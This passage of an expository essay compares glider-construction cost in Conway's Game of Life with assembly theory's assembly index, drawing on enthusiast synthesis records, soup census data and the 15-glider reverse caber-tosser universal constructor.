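Seed cost is closely related to the assembly index, which has been studied far more, mainly by chemists and people looking for life on other planets. An object's assembly index is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it from basic parts, if anything already built can be reused without counting its steps again. The index comes from assembly theory, which the chemist Leroy Cronin and the physicist Sara Walker developed with colleagues.

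Siebert, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Assembly Spaces*, give a general definition. An assembly space consists of a set of objects and a rule stating which pairs can join to make which third object. Some objects are units, which no join produces. A path is a list of joins, each of which uses only units and the products of earlier joins, and the index of x is the length of the shortest path that produces x. If the objects are strings and the units are letters, "abracadabra" has an index of 7:

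1. a + b → ab
2. ab + r → abr
3. abr + a → abra
4. abra + c → abrac
5. abrac + a → abraca
6. abraca + d → abracad
7. abracad + abra → abracadabra

Adding one letter at a time would take ten joins, but the last step saves three joins by reusing "abra". The index of a string of n letters is at most n − 1. It is at least log₂ n, because a join can at most double the length of the longest string so far. For molecules, the units are single chemical bonds, and a join merges two fragments at atoms of the same element.

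Like seed cost, the assembly index measures the least needed to produce a pattern through a history that the world allows. But it assumes that any two parts can be brought together and that further copies of a part require no extra steps. Neither assumption holds in Life, where every copy has to come out of a collision, although one collision can make several copies. For example, two gliders can leave four blocks. Abrahão, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2024), in *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression*, object that real molecules don't form one join at a time, because reactions happen in parallel. This objection doesn't apply to seed cost, which is calculated by running the actual rule on every cell at once.

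Chemists can estimate the assembly index in a laboratory, which is its great advantage. A mass spectrometer can break molecules up and sort the fragments by mass. A molecule with many distinct parts produces more distinct peaks than one made of repeated parts. Marshall, Mathis and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry*, calculated the index for several million molecules and checked that the instrument could recover it. They then tested samples from living things, meteorites, simple chemical mixtures and unlabelled sources. According to Siebert and colleagues' summary, among molecules present in the 10,000 or more copies that the instrument can detect, those with an index above 15 came only from living or technological sources. Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable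 by mass spectrometry*, now use machine learning to infer the index from the spectra without knowing the molecules' structures.

In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Sharma, Walker, Cronin and others went further and claimed to explain and quantify selection itself. Their reasoning is that chance might produce one complicated object, but a large number of identical ones needs a process that favours making them. For a sample of N objects, in which type i has index aᵢ and nᵢ copies, the quantity they call Assembly is

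A = Σ e^(aᵢ) · (nᵢ − 1) / N.

An object that occurs only once adds nothing, and each extra join multiplies a type's contribution by about 2.7.

Hazen and colleagues soon reported a counterexample to the threshold of 15. In *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions*, they calculated the index for molecule-like clusters that form in water without life and then build mineral crystals. The most complex, from the rare minerals ewingite and ilmajokite, reached 21. Siebert and colleagues reply that the threshold came from spectrometry on organic molecules and doesn't carry over to minerals, where nobody can measure individual units in the same way. That is a fair defence of the 2021 experiment, but it makes the threshold much less general, because each new material will need its own. The index counts the joins an object needs, not how readily each one happens, which depends on the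 chemistry.

### Is it just compression?

Hector Zenil and collaborators accuse assembly theory of renaming a familiar idea. In *On the salient limitations of the methods of assembly theory*, Uthamacumaran, Abrahão and colleagues (2024) found that popular compression programs classify the same kinds of sample at least as well as the assembly index does. Abrahão and colleagues then argued that the index equals the size of the smallest context-free grammar for the object. For a string, such a grammar is a list of replacement rules that generates only that string. They place the index in the Lempel–Ziv (LZ) family of compression methods, used in ZIP files, which replace a repeated stretch of data with a reference to its earlier occurrence. They also claim that it is fully equivalent to Shannon entropy, a statistical measure of unpredictability. *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy and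 Rendered Redundant* (2024) repeats the charge and calls the index "indistinguishable from popular lossless compression algorithms like ZIP".

In *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity*, Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues (2025) respond for the theory's developers with counterexamples. The strings zbzbzc and zzzbbc contain the same letters in the same numbers, so they have the same letter-count entropy. A Huffman code, which gives common letters shorter codewords, also compresses both to nine bits. But the first string has an assembly index of 4, because it can reuse "zb", while the second has an index of 5. The index also differs from the output of LZW, a common member of the LZ family. LZW extends its known strings by one letter at a time, so after *n* steps it has covered at most *n*(*n* + 1)/2 copies of a single letter, whereas *a* joins can produce 2^*a* copies.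 For 1,048,576 copies, LZW takes 1,448 steps and the assembly path takes 20.

These examples refute a strict identity, but part of the dispute is about what "equivalent" means. LZ methods approach the entropy rate on average for long strings from a random source, but they can still give different results for a particular six-letter string.

Kempes and colleagues also argue from how hard the two measures are to compute. LZ compression runs quickly, while computing the assembly index is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give fast methods for a huge class of problems that seem to have none. Masierak (2026), in *Computational Complexity of Determining the Assembly Index*, reports that critics faulted their proof for using a predefined set of joins, and gives another. In the new proof, each join corresponds to one rule of a grammar, so finding the index means finding the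 smallest grammar, which was already known to be hard. Masierak states the result for every finite alphabet, which is too broad. With only one letter, the task is to reach a given length by repeated addition, and Kempes and colleagues note that the exact difficulty of that problem is unknown.

The critics were right about the grammar, and Siebert and colleagues now accept the correspondence and use it. They get upper bounds on a string's index by adapting an existing compression method, and lower bounds by adapting an LZ method. Both bounds stay close to the true value on random strings drawn from a four-letter alphabet. Once these strings reach 54 letters, the exact program fails to finish within 100 seconds about half the time. The bounds are much poorer for molecules that aren't chain-like.

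For strings, the assembly index is a kind of description length, in a language that can only join and reuse. A path with a joins and k units takes at most about 2a·log₂(a + k) bits to write down, because each join names two earlier items. A long string with a low index therefore has a low K. But a string with a low K can have a high index, and Kempes and colleagues use this to defend the index. They imagine a polymer, a chain molecule, that spells out the first 100 digits of the number e. A short program prints those digits, but there was no computer on the early Earth to run it, and building one would have taken far more steps than building the molecule. The polymer would have had to form by joining its units, much as a random chain does, and its index is about as high as that of a random chain of the same length.

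The same reply can be made for seed cost. A seed is in effect a compressed description of its target, but it must be unpacked by either Life's rule or a machine that is part of the seed. If a seed works out the digits of e and lays them down as a row of blocks, it must include the computer, the construction machinery and whatever clears both away afterwards. For 100 digits, a seed that builds the blocks directly would almost certainly be smaller. For a long enough row, the seed with the computer would be smaller. Computation can never reduce the assembly index in this way, because its joins cannot compute.

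## What the glider construction records show

If seeds are sets of gliders from far away and each glider adds 1 to the cost, the enthusiasts' glider syntheses already give estimates of seed cost for about 2.8 million still lifes. Nobody knows the true minimum for most of these, so the records also show how a cost measure behaves when people have to rely on the best synthesis found so far.

### How gliders build things

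The simplest recipes are single collisions. Catagolue's *Boat (xs5_253)* lists a two-glider recipe for the boat, a still life of five cells. It takes eight steps:

```
step 0      step 3      step 5      step 8
........    ........    ....O...    ........
O.O.....    ..O.....    ....OOO.    ........
.OO.....    ...OOOO.    .....OO.    ...O....
.O...OOO    .OOO.O..    .OOO....    ..O.O...
.....O..    ......O.    ..OO....    ...OO...
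......O.    ........    ........    ........
```

The glider at the upper left moves down and to the right, and the other moves up and to the left. For two steps they don't affect each other. Then a dead cell between them has one live neighbour in the first glider and two in the second, so it comes to life and the gliders merge. The number of live cells rises from 10 to 11, then drops to 7, and at step eight only the boat remains. The gliders' earlier paths never cross, so both could have started arbitrarily far away.

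Two gliders can collide in 71 ways, ignoring rotations and reflections. According to LifeWiki, 28 of these collisions leave nothing, six leave a block, three leave a blinker, two leave a pond (a ring of eight cells), one leaves a boat, and one leaves an eater (the seven-cell still life that can absorb gliders). According to a copy of the Life Lexicon on Code Maven, the gliders meet head-on in 17 of the 28 collisions that leave nothing, and at right angles in the other 11.

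The list of two-glider collisions is complete, so any still life missing from it needs at least three gliders. A ship is a boat with one more live cell. No two-glider collision produces only a ship, so the three-glider recipe in Catagolue's *Ship (xs6_356)* uses the fewest gliders possible.

Costs of four or more gliders are less certain, because there are infinitely many three-glider collisions. Two gliders can collide and send out a new glider, which a third can hit at any distance. LifeWiki's *3-glider collision* describes a database of 464,746 such collisions that an enthusiast known as 2718281828 compiled in 2017. No such list can be complete, so a pattern whose best recorded recipe uses four gliders might still have an undiscovered one that uses three.

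Bigger targets usually need several stages, with pauses of any length between them. Builders first make stationary objects, called bait, and then hit them with more gliders. A converter is a collision that turns one stationary object into another. For example, LifeWiki's *Tutorials/Glider syntheses* builds a 25-cell oscillator with 14 gliders. Five gliders make the first version, and three more turn a boat on its edge into a ship. Further converters replace one end at a time, leaving the rest of the object intact. Any cleanup gliders must also leave the target untouched.

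Many recipes come from soups. The tutorial's example is an oscillator with a block attached, for which an older database listed a 12-glider recipe. This pattern appears at step 919 of one soup, and going back 20 steps shows the four nearby objects that reacted to form it. Two gliders can make each object, which gives an eight-glider recipe, though Catagolue already had one with five.

### How enthusiasts covered 1.6 million still lifes

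In the 1990s David Buckingham found recipes for all the still lifes of up to 14 cells. A group effort reached 17 cells in May 2014. After that, enthusiasts finished one size at a time:

| Live cells | Still lifes | All buildable by |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 19,044 | October 2019 |
| 19 | 45,759 | February 2020 |
| 20 | 112,243 | March 2021 |
| 21 | 273,188 | November 2022 |
| 22 | 672,172 | August 2024 |
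| 23 | 1,646,147 | December 2025 |

Finding glider constructions for the 18-cell still lifes took more than five years after the 17-cell ones were done. The 23-cell still lifes took sixteen months, although there are 86 times as many of them as 18-cell ones. Nobody could work through that many patterns by hand, and the tutorial describes the software that makes this feasible.

Catagolue stores converters as separate components and treats them like roads on a map, where each object is a town and the length of a road is the number of gliders the converter uses. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard route-finding method, then finds the shortest known route from an empty grid to each object. Another program tries every new converter on the other objects it might fit. One discovery can therefore supply recipes for many still lifes, and if it reduces the number of gliders needed to make an intermediate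 object, it also reduces the number needed for everything built from that object.

The final result is easy to trust because enthusiasts already had a complete count of the still lifes with 23 cells, and anyone can check a recipe by running it. A post by the forum user vilc on 27 December 2025 marked the end of the project. The run of complete sizes must end between 24 and 154 cells, since at least one still life of 154 cells is unbuildable.

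### What still lifes cost

These are the lowest known numbers of gliders needed to build each pattern, taken from LifeWiki, and the per-cell figures calculated from them. They exclude the 15-glider method that can build any buildable pattern.

| Live cells | Still lifes | Average cost | Average per cell | Highest cost | Highest per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 3 | 0.75 |
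| 8 | 9 | 3.6 | 0.44 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 121 | 5.0 | 0.41 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 14 | 619 | 6.0 | 0.43 | 9 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 3,286 | 7.7 | 0.48 | 12 | 0.75 |
| 18 | 19,044 | 9.8 | 0.54 | 23 | 1.28 |
| 20 | 112,243 | 12.8 | 0.64 | 52 | 2.60 |
| 22 | 672,172 | 16.3 | 0.74 | 123 | 5.59 |

At every size in LifeWiki's table, some still life takes only two to four gliders to construct. The 22-cell still lifes range from 4 gliders to 123. LifeWiki doesn't yet give an average or a maximum for 23 cells.

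Size is an even worse guide to the number of gliders needed among larger patterns. LifeWiki's *Small pseudo still lifes* lists patterns that can be split into separately stable parts. One of these, a pair of paperclips (a common 14-cell still life), has 28 cells and takes six gliders. Another has 32 cells and takes 76 gliders. Regular patterns can take very few gliders for their size. A post from August 2025 in the forum's *Still Life Synthesis Thread* estimates that a very long double row of blocks, with N blocks in each row, takes about 3N/4 gliders, which is less than a tenth of a glider per cell.

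### How much the records depend on searching

The figures in LifeWiki's table change quickly, as an older copy with notes from March 2024 shows. The copy online in 2026 has notes from October 2025.

| Live cells | Average, 2024 copy | Average, 2026 copy | Highest, 2024 copy | Highest, 2026 copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.98 | 4.97 | 7 | 6 |
| 16 | 7.88 | 7.70 | 13 | 12 |
| 18 | 10.44 | 9.79 | 28 | 23 |
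| 19 | 11.74 | 11.42 | 46 | 34 |
| 20 | 13.21 | 12.79 | 113 | 52 |
| 21 | 14.88 | 14.47 | 115 | 79 |

The highest recorded cost among 20-cell still lifes fell by more than half in those nineteen months, although the still lifes themselves did not change. Recorded costs are only upper bounds, so the pattern with the highest recorded cost at a given size may be hard to build, or it may just not have received much attention.

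Posts from 2026 in the *Still Life Synthesis Thread* show how many more gliders a known recipe can use than necessary. Around the start of May, a forum member posted a 35-glider recipe for a 20-cell still life. Within about three days, others had cut it to 29, 28 and then 25. The member who reached 28 described the technique as "throwing stuff at a wall and seeing what sticks". In June, a soup supplied an 11-glider recipe for a 29-cell still life whose previous recipe used 129.

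Automated searches find similar reductions in the number of gliders needed. In April 2025 a forum user called mvr reported a reduction from 14 gliders to 5 for a 23-cell still life in the *Still Life Synthesis Thread*. *Quickly Detecting Cool Still Lifes* describes a program that crashes six randomly placed gliders together and looks for anything unusual in the debris.

Recipes that use only a few gliders can go unnoticed for years, even for small patterns. Heinrich Koenig found a three-glider recipe for the pentadecathlon, a well-known oscillator, in 1997, when most people assumed that a recipe that small would already have been found. Bob Shemyakin found one for the bi-pond, a 16-cell still life, in 2014.

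This makes it hard to interpret the rise in gliders per cell. Larger still lifes may be harder to build for their size, or people may have spent less time on each one.

The highest costs mostly reflect unfinished searching. According to *14-, 15-, and 16-bit still life syntheses* (2016), the last 14-cell still life got below one glider per cell in October 2016, with a 12-glider recipe. The highest cost at that size is now 9 gliders. Enthusiasts brought every 15-cell still life below one glider per cell a month later, the 16-cell ones in May 2017 and the 17-cell ones in September 2019. At 18 cells, 128 still lifes cost at least one glider per cell in March 2024, and 63 did in October 2025. At 22 cells, 80,064 still do, or 12% of the total. People have been lowering the costs at progressively larger sizes, so the jump between 17 and 22 cells probably reflects how far they have got more than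 it reflects the patterns themselves.

The averages are better evidence, because a few bad recipes affect them less. From 12 to 17 cells, the average per cell rises by 24%, from 0.41 to 0.51. Nineteen months of further searching lowered the averages at those sizes by 0.3% to 4.5%. Unless there are many more reductions that current methods can't find, part of that rise is real.

The averages are less reliable above 17 cells. The average at 18 cells fell by 6.2% between the two copies of the table, while those from 19 to 21 cells fell by only about 3%. The larger still lifes are unlikely to be closer to their true minimum, so the smaller fall probably means that people have worked on them less. The average of 16.3 at 22 cells can't be the true average number of gliders needed, since no buildable pattern needs more than 15. At best it describes ordinary recipes, in which the gliders start fairly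 close together.

The number of still lifes appears to grow too slowly to explain the whole rise in the average number of gliders needed. Each extra cell multiplies the number of still lifes by about 2.45, and each still life needs its own recipe. Going from two gliders to three multiplies the number of possible collisions by more than 6,500, from 71 to at least 464,746, which is about as much as the number of still lifes grows over ten extra cells. Most collisions make nothing useful, so this comparison is rough, but the average rises by nearly two gliders between 21 and 22 cells alone. The rest of the rise must come from awkward shapes that need many separate conversions or from our not having found recipes that use fewer gliders, and we can't tell from the records how much each contributes.

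### What spaceships cost

Recorded costs for spaceships range from a handful of gliders to more than a hundred thousand:

| Spaceship | First recipe | Fewest gliders |
|---|---|---|
| Loafer | 2013 | 8 |
| Copperhead | 2016 | 13 |
| 60P5H2V0 | 2003 | 33 |
| 58P5H1V1 | 2020 | 99 |
| 56P6H1V0 | 2020 | 271 |
| Canada Grey | 2021 | 398 |
| 0hd Demonoid | 2015 | 12,016 |
| Camelship | 2019 | 26,614 |
| Gemini | 2015 | 173,449 |

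A name such as 60P5H2V0 gives the number of live cells, the period and the distance travelled. The three spaceships with names of this kind have nearly the same number of cells, but the smallest takes eight times as many gliders to build as the largest. The number of gliders is also a poor guide to how hard it was to find a recipe. Tim Coe discovered 60P5H2V0 in 1996, and Noam Elkies suggested in 2000 that gliders might be able to build it. The first attempts came close, but Elkies and Jason Summers didn't find the last step until 2003. Nobody has found a recipe for Sir Robin, a spaceship that travels at an oblique angle, so it isn't in the records, and the number of gliders needed to build it is unknown but not necessarily infinite.

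Gemini, the self-copying spaceship, takes far more gliders to build than any small still life, as it should under a measure of construction. But it takes only 0.2 gliders per live cell, less than a third of the average for a 22-cell still life. Gemini consists mostly of a stream of perhaps 170,000 instruction gliders, and the recipe uses roughly one glider to make each of them, so the total depends mostly on the length of the instructions.

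Later self-constructing spaceships use shorter instructions. The 0hd Demonoid also builds copies of itself as it travels, though in a different direction from Gemini, and its recipe uses 12,016 gliders, about a fourteenth as many as Gemini's. If any self-constructing spaceship will do, at most 12,016 gliders are needed, and the other 161,433 in Gemini's recipe would count only if the target were Gemini in particular.

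### Comparing cost with frequency

The alternative is to measure improbability, and Catagolue's census provides data for that too. According to LifeWiki, Catagolue's volunteers randomly fill a 16-by-16 square of cells, each equally likely to be live or dead, and run this "soup" on an otherwise empty, infinite grid until it settles. By June 2026 they had run more than 587 trillion soups and counted more than seven quadrillion objects.

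LifeWiki's *List of still lifes with 4-10 cells* gives each pattern's rarity as the number of bits by which it is rarer than the block. The block's 30.9% share corresponds to 1.7 bits, so adding 1.7 to each figure gives −log₂ of the pattern's share of all objects:

| Pattern | Live cells | Improbability in bits | Glider cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 4 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Beehive | 6 | 2.6 | 2 |
| Boat | 5 | 4.5 | 2 |
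| Ship | 6 | 5.0 | 3 |
| Tub | 4 | 6.7 | 3 |
| Pond | 8 | 6.7 | 2 |
| Eater | 7 | 12.7 | 2 |
| Aircraft carrier | 6 | 13.7 | 4 |
| Hat | 9 | 17.0 | 3 |
| Long hook with tail | 9 | 24.8 | 5 |

The two measures agree fairly well across all 31 still lifes of up to nine cells, with a correlation of 0.86. Each extra glider goes with about 6.7 more bits of improbability. We should expect some agreement, because a recipe for building a pattern on purpose is also a way for it to form by accident. Soups emit many gliders, and a collision that needs only two will happen by chance more often than one that needs five. The coding theorem relates short programs to likely outputs for much the same reason.

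Part of the agreement may come from the way people search. A common object appears in thousands of soups, any of which might reveal a recipe that uses few gliders, while a rare object appears in only a few. This would make the recorded glider counts for rare patterns too high. It can't affect counts of two and three gliders, which are exact.

Even so, cost and improbability sometimes differ sharply. The eater is about 2,000 times rarer than the block, yet both take two gliders. The tub has only four cells and is about 64 times as common as the eater, but it takes one more glider. The hat is about ten times rarer than the aircraft carrier, but its three-glider recipe uses one fewer glider than the carrier's best known recipe. In all these cases, a precise arrangement makes the pattern with few gliders, but soups seldom produce that arrangement.

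The eater also shows how much a pattern's improbability depends on the default distribution. Suppose the default is a uniformly random choice among the 71 two-glider collisions. Six of them leave a block and one leaves an eater, so the eater is only 2.6 bits less probable than the block. If the default is the debris of soups, the difference is 11 bits. Both patterns need two gliders, whichever default is used.

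There is no standard soup either. LifeWiki's *Common* describes an earlier census by Achim Flammenkamp, who started with 37.5% of the cells live on a grid of 2,048 by 2,048 cells. The grid's opposite edges join, so gliders return to the debris instead of escaping. There is no reason to treat either census as the better model of what would happen without an optimizer.

An object's frequency also depends on everything that happens in a soup, so changing the rules can alter it without affecting the object's recipe, which depends only on its own collision. LifeWiki's *OCA:Pedestrian Life/List of common objects* covers a variant of Life in which a dead cell also comes to life if all eight of its neighbours are live. Blinkers make up a 55% smaller share of the debris there than in Life, and boats a 15% larger share. But a boat still takes two gliders, because no dead cell ever has more than six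 live neighbours in the recipe above.

Size doesn't predict frequency well. The fourteener, a 14-cell still life, is the 43rd most common still life according to *Quickly Detecting Cool Still Lifes*. There are 463 smaller still lifes, so it must be more common than at least 421 of them.

The biggest practical difference between the measures is the range of objects each can measure. The census has found 553,848 kinds of object, including oscillators and spaceships, so at least 2.2 million of the 2.8 million still lifes with known recipes have never appeared in it. An object seen once among seven quadrillion has an improbability of about 53 bits, and we can infer from the census only that the missing still lifes are probably about that rare or rarer. Each of them has a recipe, which gives an upper limit on the number of gliders needed to build it. The 14-glider oscillator from the tutorial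 has no sample soups either, although its recipe uses fewer gliders than that of the average 22-cell still life.

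## How fifteen gliders can build anything buildable

The 15-glider method that enthusiasts leave out of their tables has to work for infinitely many patterns, and each needs its own starting arrangement. Berger (2022) points out in *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* that arrangements of a fixed number of gliders differ only in where the gliders start, so some of the distances between them must be enormous. The method encodes the instructions for a universal constructor in one of these distances.

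Older universal constructors stored their instructions in objects. According to LifeWiki's *Universal constructor*, Conway proved that universal constructors exist in Life. In *A Prototype Programmable Universal Constructor for Conway's Life*, Chapman (2004) announced a prototype made with Dave Greene. Its program is a row of boats, which stand for 1, and blocks, which stand for 0, and the machine takes 850 steps to read each one. A longer program needs a longer row, which takes more gliders to build, but the 15-glider machine, called a reverse caber-tosser, needs no row.

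### Reading a distance as a program

The machine sends a glider toward a distant object that is moving toward it, and the collision sends a glider back. In the first design the object was a Cordership, a spaceship that moves eight cells diagonally every 96 steps, or one cell every twelve. A glider moves one cell every four. If they start D cells apart, they meet after

D / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3D steps,

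and the returning glider takes another 3D steps to get back. In those 6D steps the Cordership has come D/2 cells closer, so the next round trip takes half as long. The machine's name refers to Dean Hickerson's caber tosser of 1991, in which the spaceship moves away and the distance doubles each time.

The Cordership would take 12D steps to reach the machine, so each round trip lasts half of the time left before it arrives. Suppose the machine has a clock that beats every 256 steps and sends gliders only on a beat. If the Cordership is an even number of beats away, the glider returns on a beat. If it is an odd number away, the glider returns halfway between two beats, and the machine waits 128 steps before sending the next one. Each time the machine sends a glider, the Cordership is therefore half as many beats away as it was the last time, rounded down, and the timing of the last glider's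 return gives the remainder.

Here is an idealized run in which the Cordership starts 43 beats away, or about 917 cells:

| Beats until arrival | Round trip in beats | Glider returns | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 21.5 | between beats | 1 |
| 21 | 10.5 | between beats | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | on a beat | 0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | between beats | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | on a beat | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | between beats | 1 |

In binary, 43 is 101011, and the machine has read those digits from right to left. Starting the Cordership at a different distance gives different instructions, and each extra digit roughly doubles the distance. The mathematician Adam Goucher, replying to Gustone (2019), *How does the RCT universal constructor work?*, also described the distance as a binary number from which the machine removes one digit at a time.

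### From bits to patterns

Goucher and Greene designed the first version in 2018. Greene explains in *Fixed Cost Glider Construction, Part II* (2018) that each bit selects one of two operations on a block. PULL moves the block one cell along a diagonal, and DFIRE destroys it and releases a glider sideways. A string of PULLs followed by a DFIRE sends a glider along whichever path the designer wants. Each DFIRE uses up a block, so a separate engine lays down an endless line of blocks. Every new glider needs a block from farther away, and the instructions get longer as the construction proceeds.

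The sideways gliders arrive one at a time and from one direction, while an ordinary glider synthesis may need several to arrive from different directions at the right moments. The single gliders can instead be used to build a group of stationary objects that releases a synchronized burst of gliders when one more glider hits it. The burst then carries out the ordinary synthesis. According to LifeWiki, it has been "convincingly shown (though not yet formally proven)" that one kind of sideways glider is enough to build anything buildable.

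### From 329 gliders to 15

The idea became popular because of a hoax. In 2015 a forum member claimed to have intercepted a secret signal from MIT about a huge spaceship that 386 gliders could build. Goucher found the number plausible, whatever its origin. If 385 gliders could build a universal constructor, the distance to the last glider could contain the entire blueprint. LifeWiki's *Reverse caber-tosser* records how the number of gliders then fell:

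| Date | Gliders | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 329 | First synthesis, with fixed machinery at the center |
| June 2018 | 58 | Moving engines in place of the fixed machinery |
| July 2018 | 35 | Fewer streams of gliders |
| July 2020 | 32 | No line of blocks, and a cheaper approaching object |
| September 2020 | 17 | Four engines in place of all earlier machinery |
| April 2022 | 16 | Two engines from seven gliders instead of eight |
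| November 2022 | 15 | No separate glider for the first construction target |

Most of the reductions came from switch engines, which travel at the same speed as a Cordership. One kind fires a steady stream of gliders ahead of it and leaves a trail of debris behind. Four gliders are enough to build one, far fewer than were needed for the machinery these engines replaced.

In the 17-glider design, which Daniel Vargas proposed, the approaching object is itself a switch engine. According to Greene's *Current RCT Technology, Part 1* (2022), the streams from all four engines meet at the center, where the gliders mostly destroy one another, but occasionally one escapes toward the approaching engine. It hits the engine at one of two points in the engine's cycle. In one case the collision sends back an extra glider, and in the other it leaves a gap in the engine's own stream. When these reach the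 center, the extra glider lets one glider through to the construction site and the gap lets two through, which gives the machine its 0 and 1.

Fifteen may not be the minimum. Vargas thought 13 might be possible with one fewer engine, and the change that reduced 16 to 15 might reduce that to 12.

### What more than a million bits are for

A choice between one glider and two is a very inefficient way to control a construction site. The instructions therefore begin by building a second-stage constructor, which takes over the same stream of bits, reads it in groups of nine and does about twelve times as much construction per bit. Berger gives the number of bits for each part of a recipe whose target is Alan Hensel's decimal counter, a 1994 pattern that displays numbers:

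| Task | Bits |
|---|---|
| Build the second-stage constructor | 1,274,729 |
| Build another constructor that reads stored bits | 192,584 |
| Clean up most of the debris | 133,900 |
| Build the counter | 58,173 |
| Finish cleaning up and set off the counter | 8,020 |

Only about 3.5% of the bits describe the counter. The second stage is optional, but it saves more bits than it adds. For the 35-glider design, Goucher estimated that leaving out all such improvements would multiply the number of bits by 1,000 to 10,000.

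Each bit doubles the distance. The second-stage constructor takes more than 1.2 million bits, so the distance must be at least about 2^1,200,000 cells, a number with about 361,000 digits. For the whole recipe, the distance has more than 500,000 digits.

Such distances make cleaning up difficult. At the end the engines crash into the center, leaving comparably long trails of debris, and no recipe could include a separate instruction for every piece. The constructor builds Corderships that fly along the trails and destroy the debris, so the same instructions work for a trail of any length. The plan for the 16-glider version in Greene's *Current RCT Technology, Part 3* (2022) uses 106 Corderships. Objects at the far ends of the trails absorb them, and the last of these objects releases a glider that triggers the target. All this has to happen after the crash, when no more bits can arrive, so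 the machine stores the remaining instructions in long loops of gliders.

Nobody can run one of these recipes step by step from start to finish. In April 2022 Goucher published a recipe of about 2,000 bits that builds a shillelagh, an eight-cell still life, and leaves a lot of debris. It takes about 5.23 × 10^615 steps. Software that skips over repetitive stretches can run it in two hours, but the running time appears to grow with the cube of the recipe's length. Demonstrations of the complete process use a shortcut, in which colliding pairs of spaceships supply most of the bits. In the 15-glider demonstration of the counter, only 28 bits come from the actual distance. Once supplied, the bits have the same effects as in the real pattern.

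In 2024 Vladan Majerech reduced the instructions for the mechanism itself from 1,563,674 bits to 579,587. This divides the distance by a number with nearly 300,000 digits, but the pattern is still far too large to run.

### Why counting gliders fails

If every buildable pattern has a glider cost from 1 to 15, infinitely many of them must have the same cost. Gemini and a fleet of a million Geminis each have a true glider cost of at most 15, though Gemini's best ordinary recipe uses far more gliders. Glider cost still distinguishes a block from a ship, but it can't rank complicated patterns.

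The constant limit also makes some theorems mean less than they seem to. Greene's *Less Than Two Gliders Per Cell, For All Constructible Still Lifes* (2019) appeared after somebody found a way to build a 17-cell still life with 33 gliders, the last of that size that had needed two or more per cell. For constructible still lifes of 18 cells or more, the proof uses only their size. The universal constructor at the time could build any of them with 35 gliders, which is less than twice 18.

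If only gliders count, saving one justifies almost any increase in the pattern's size. Greene estimated that using one or two gliders more than the minimum of 329 would have shrunk the pattern by a factor of at least 10^100. An engineer would gladly add those gliders, but they would worsen the pattern's score on a measure that minimizes glider count.

The record keepers avoid the problem by leaving the method out. LifeWiki labels its table of still lifes "excluding RCT constructions" and adds footnotes to entries with high glider counts saying that 15 gliders would be enough. LifeWiki's *Patterns constructible by a given number of gliders* sorts patterns by the number of gliders needed to build them "efficiently", without defining the word. In *Suggested LifeWiki edits*, vilc (2026) describes this list as an overview of the state of the art in synthesis efficiency. That is a good practical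 reason to exclude the method, because including it would change every entry above 15 to 15, and the list would no longer show what people have learned about building patterns.

As a definition, though, the exclusion is weak because it bans only one named method. Someone could design a 100-glider machine that encodes most of its instructions in a distance, and the ban would not cover it. A limit on distance or time would cover it, but would also exclude harmless recipes, since an ordinary synthesis can pause for any length of time between stages. Lengthening such a pause does not affect the result, whereas moving the approaching engine by one beat changes the instructions. A principled rule could therefore count the bits needed to specify each distance precisely enough for the recipe to work.

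This rule would keep the method out of the still-life tables without an explicit ban. The 22-cell still life that takes the most gliders has a recipe with 123. Even at a generous 50 bits per glider, that comes to 6,150 bits, about a hundredth of what Majerech's mechanism requires before it builds anything. For Gemini, either method could need fewer bits.

### Charging for the arrangement in bits

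Suppose we measure a seed by the length in bits of a plain list of its gliders, with their directions, paths and timings. If several gliders share the same enormous distance, the list gives it once. For any given length, only finitely many seeds have shorter lists, so the measure can rank complicated patterns again.

For every buildable still life x, the seed cost C(x) should equal the description length K(x) up to a constant, because a machine inside Life can do the decompressing. We saw earlier that this equality is automatic if an outside computer can compress the list first, but here none does.

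One half of this has a short proof. A program can contain the list of gliders, run Life from there and print the grid once it stops changing. So

K(x) ≤ C(x) + a constant.

The other half, C(x) ≤ K(x) + a constant, is a sketch:

1. **Build a computer.** The first part of the distance contains instructions for a universal computer connected to a construction arm. These are the same for every target, so they add only a constant. Rendell (2014), in *Turing Machine Universality of the Game of Life*, proved by building one that Life can contain a universal computer, and Rendell's *A Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life* gives it a memory that keeps growing through collisions. Goucher built a combined computer and constructor in 2009. Converting such a machine into a 15-glider recipe is a sketched step, since nobody has done it.
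2. **Run the shortest program for x.** The rest of the distance spells out this program, which adds K(x) bits. Given the computer, this step is proved.
3. **Find a synthesis.** The program's output tells the machine what x looks like but not how to make it. The machine can try every possible glider synthesis, running each for longer and longer, until one leaves exactly x. Since x is buildable, the search must succeed, so this step is also proved.
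4. **Build x.** This depends on the universality of the construction arm, the claim that LifeWiki regards as convincing but not formally proven.
5. **Remove everything else.** The existing recipes can remove a machine of known size. This one would also have to take apart a memory that could have grown to any length. It could presumably do so piece by piece, but that is only a sketch.

The list also has to mark where the digits of the distance end. The program for x already marks its own end, and a suitable code can use that to do this. An ordinary number encoding would add a small logarithmic term, about 30 bits for a million-bit recipe.

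The constant is a serious limitation in practice. With Majerech's mechanism it is more than half a million bits before adding the computer, while a plain list for any still life in the tables takes a few thousand bits at most. For everything enthusiasts have catalogued at that size, the ordinary recipes determine how many bits are needed, and we learn almost nothing from the equality with K. We can only guess how much smaller the constant could become.

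For very large targets, this version of seed cost shares two weaknesses with K. It is high for random patterns, and it doesn't count the computation needed to produce a pattern.

### Charging for distance or time

If the price counts every cell of distance or every step of time, a recipe of n bits stored in a distance has a price of about 2ⁿ. Goucher's shillelagh would have a price of more than 10^615 steps, although every eight-cell still life, including the shillelagh, has an ordinary recipe with at most four gliders. Chapman and Greene's constructor can read 1,000 bits from its row of boats and blocks in 850,000 steps, whereas the same 1,000 bits stored in a distance would take a number of steps with more than 300 digits.

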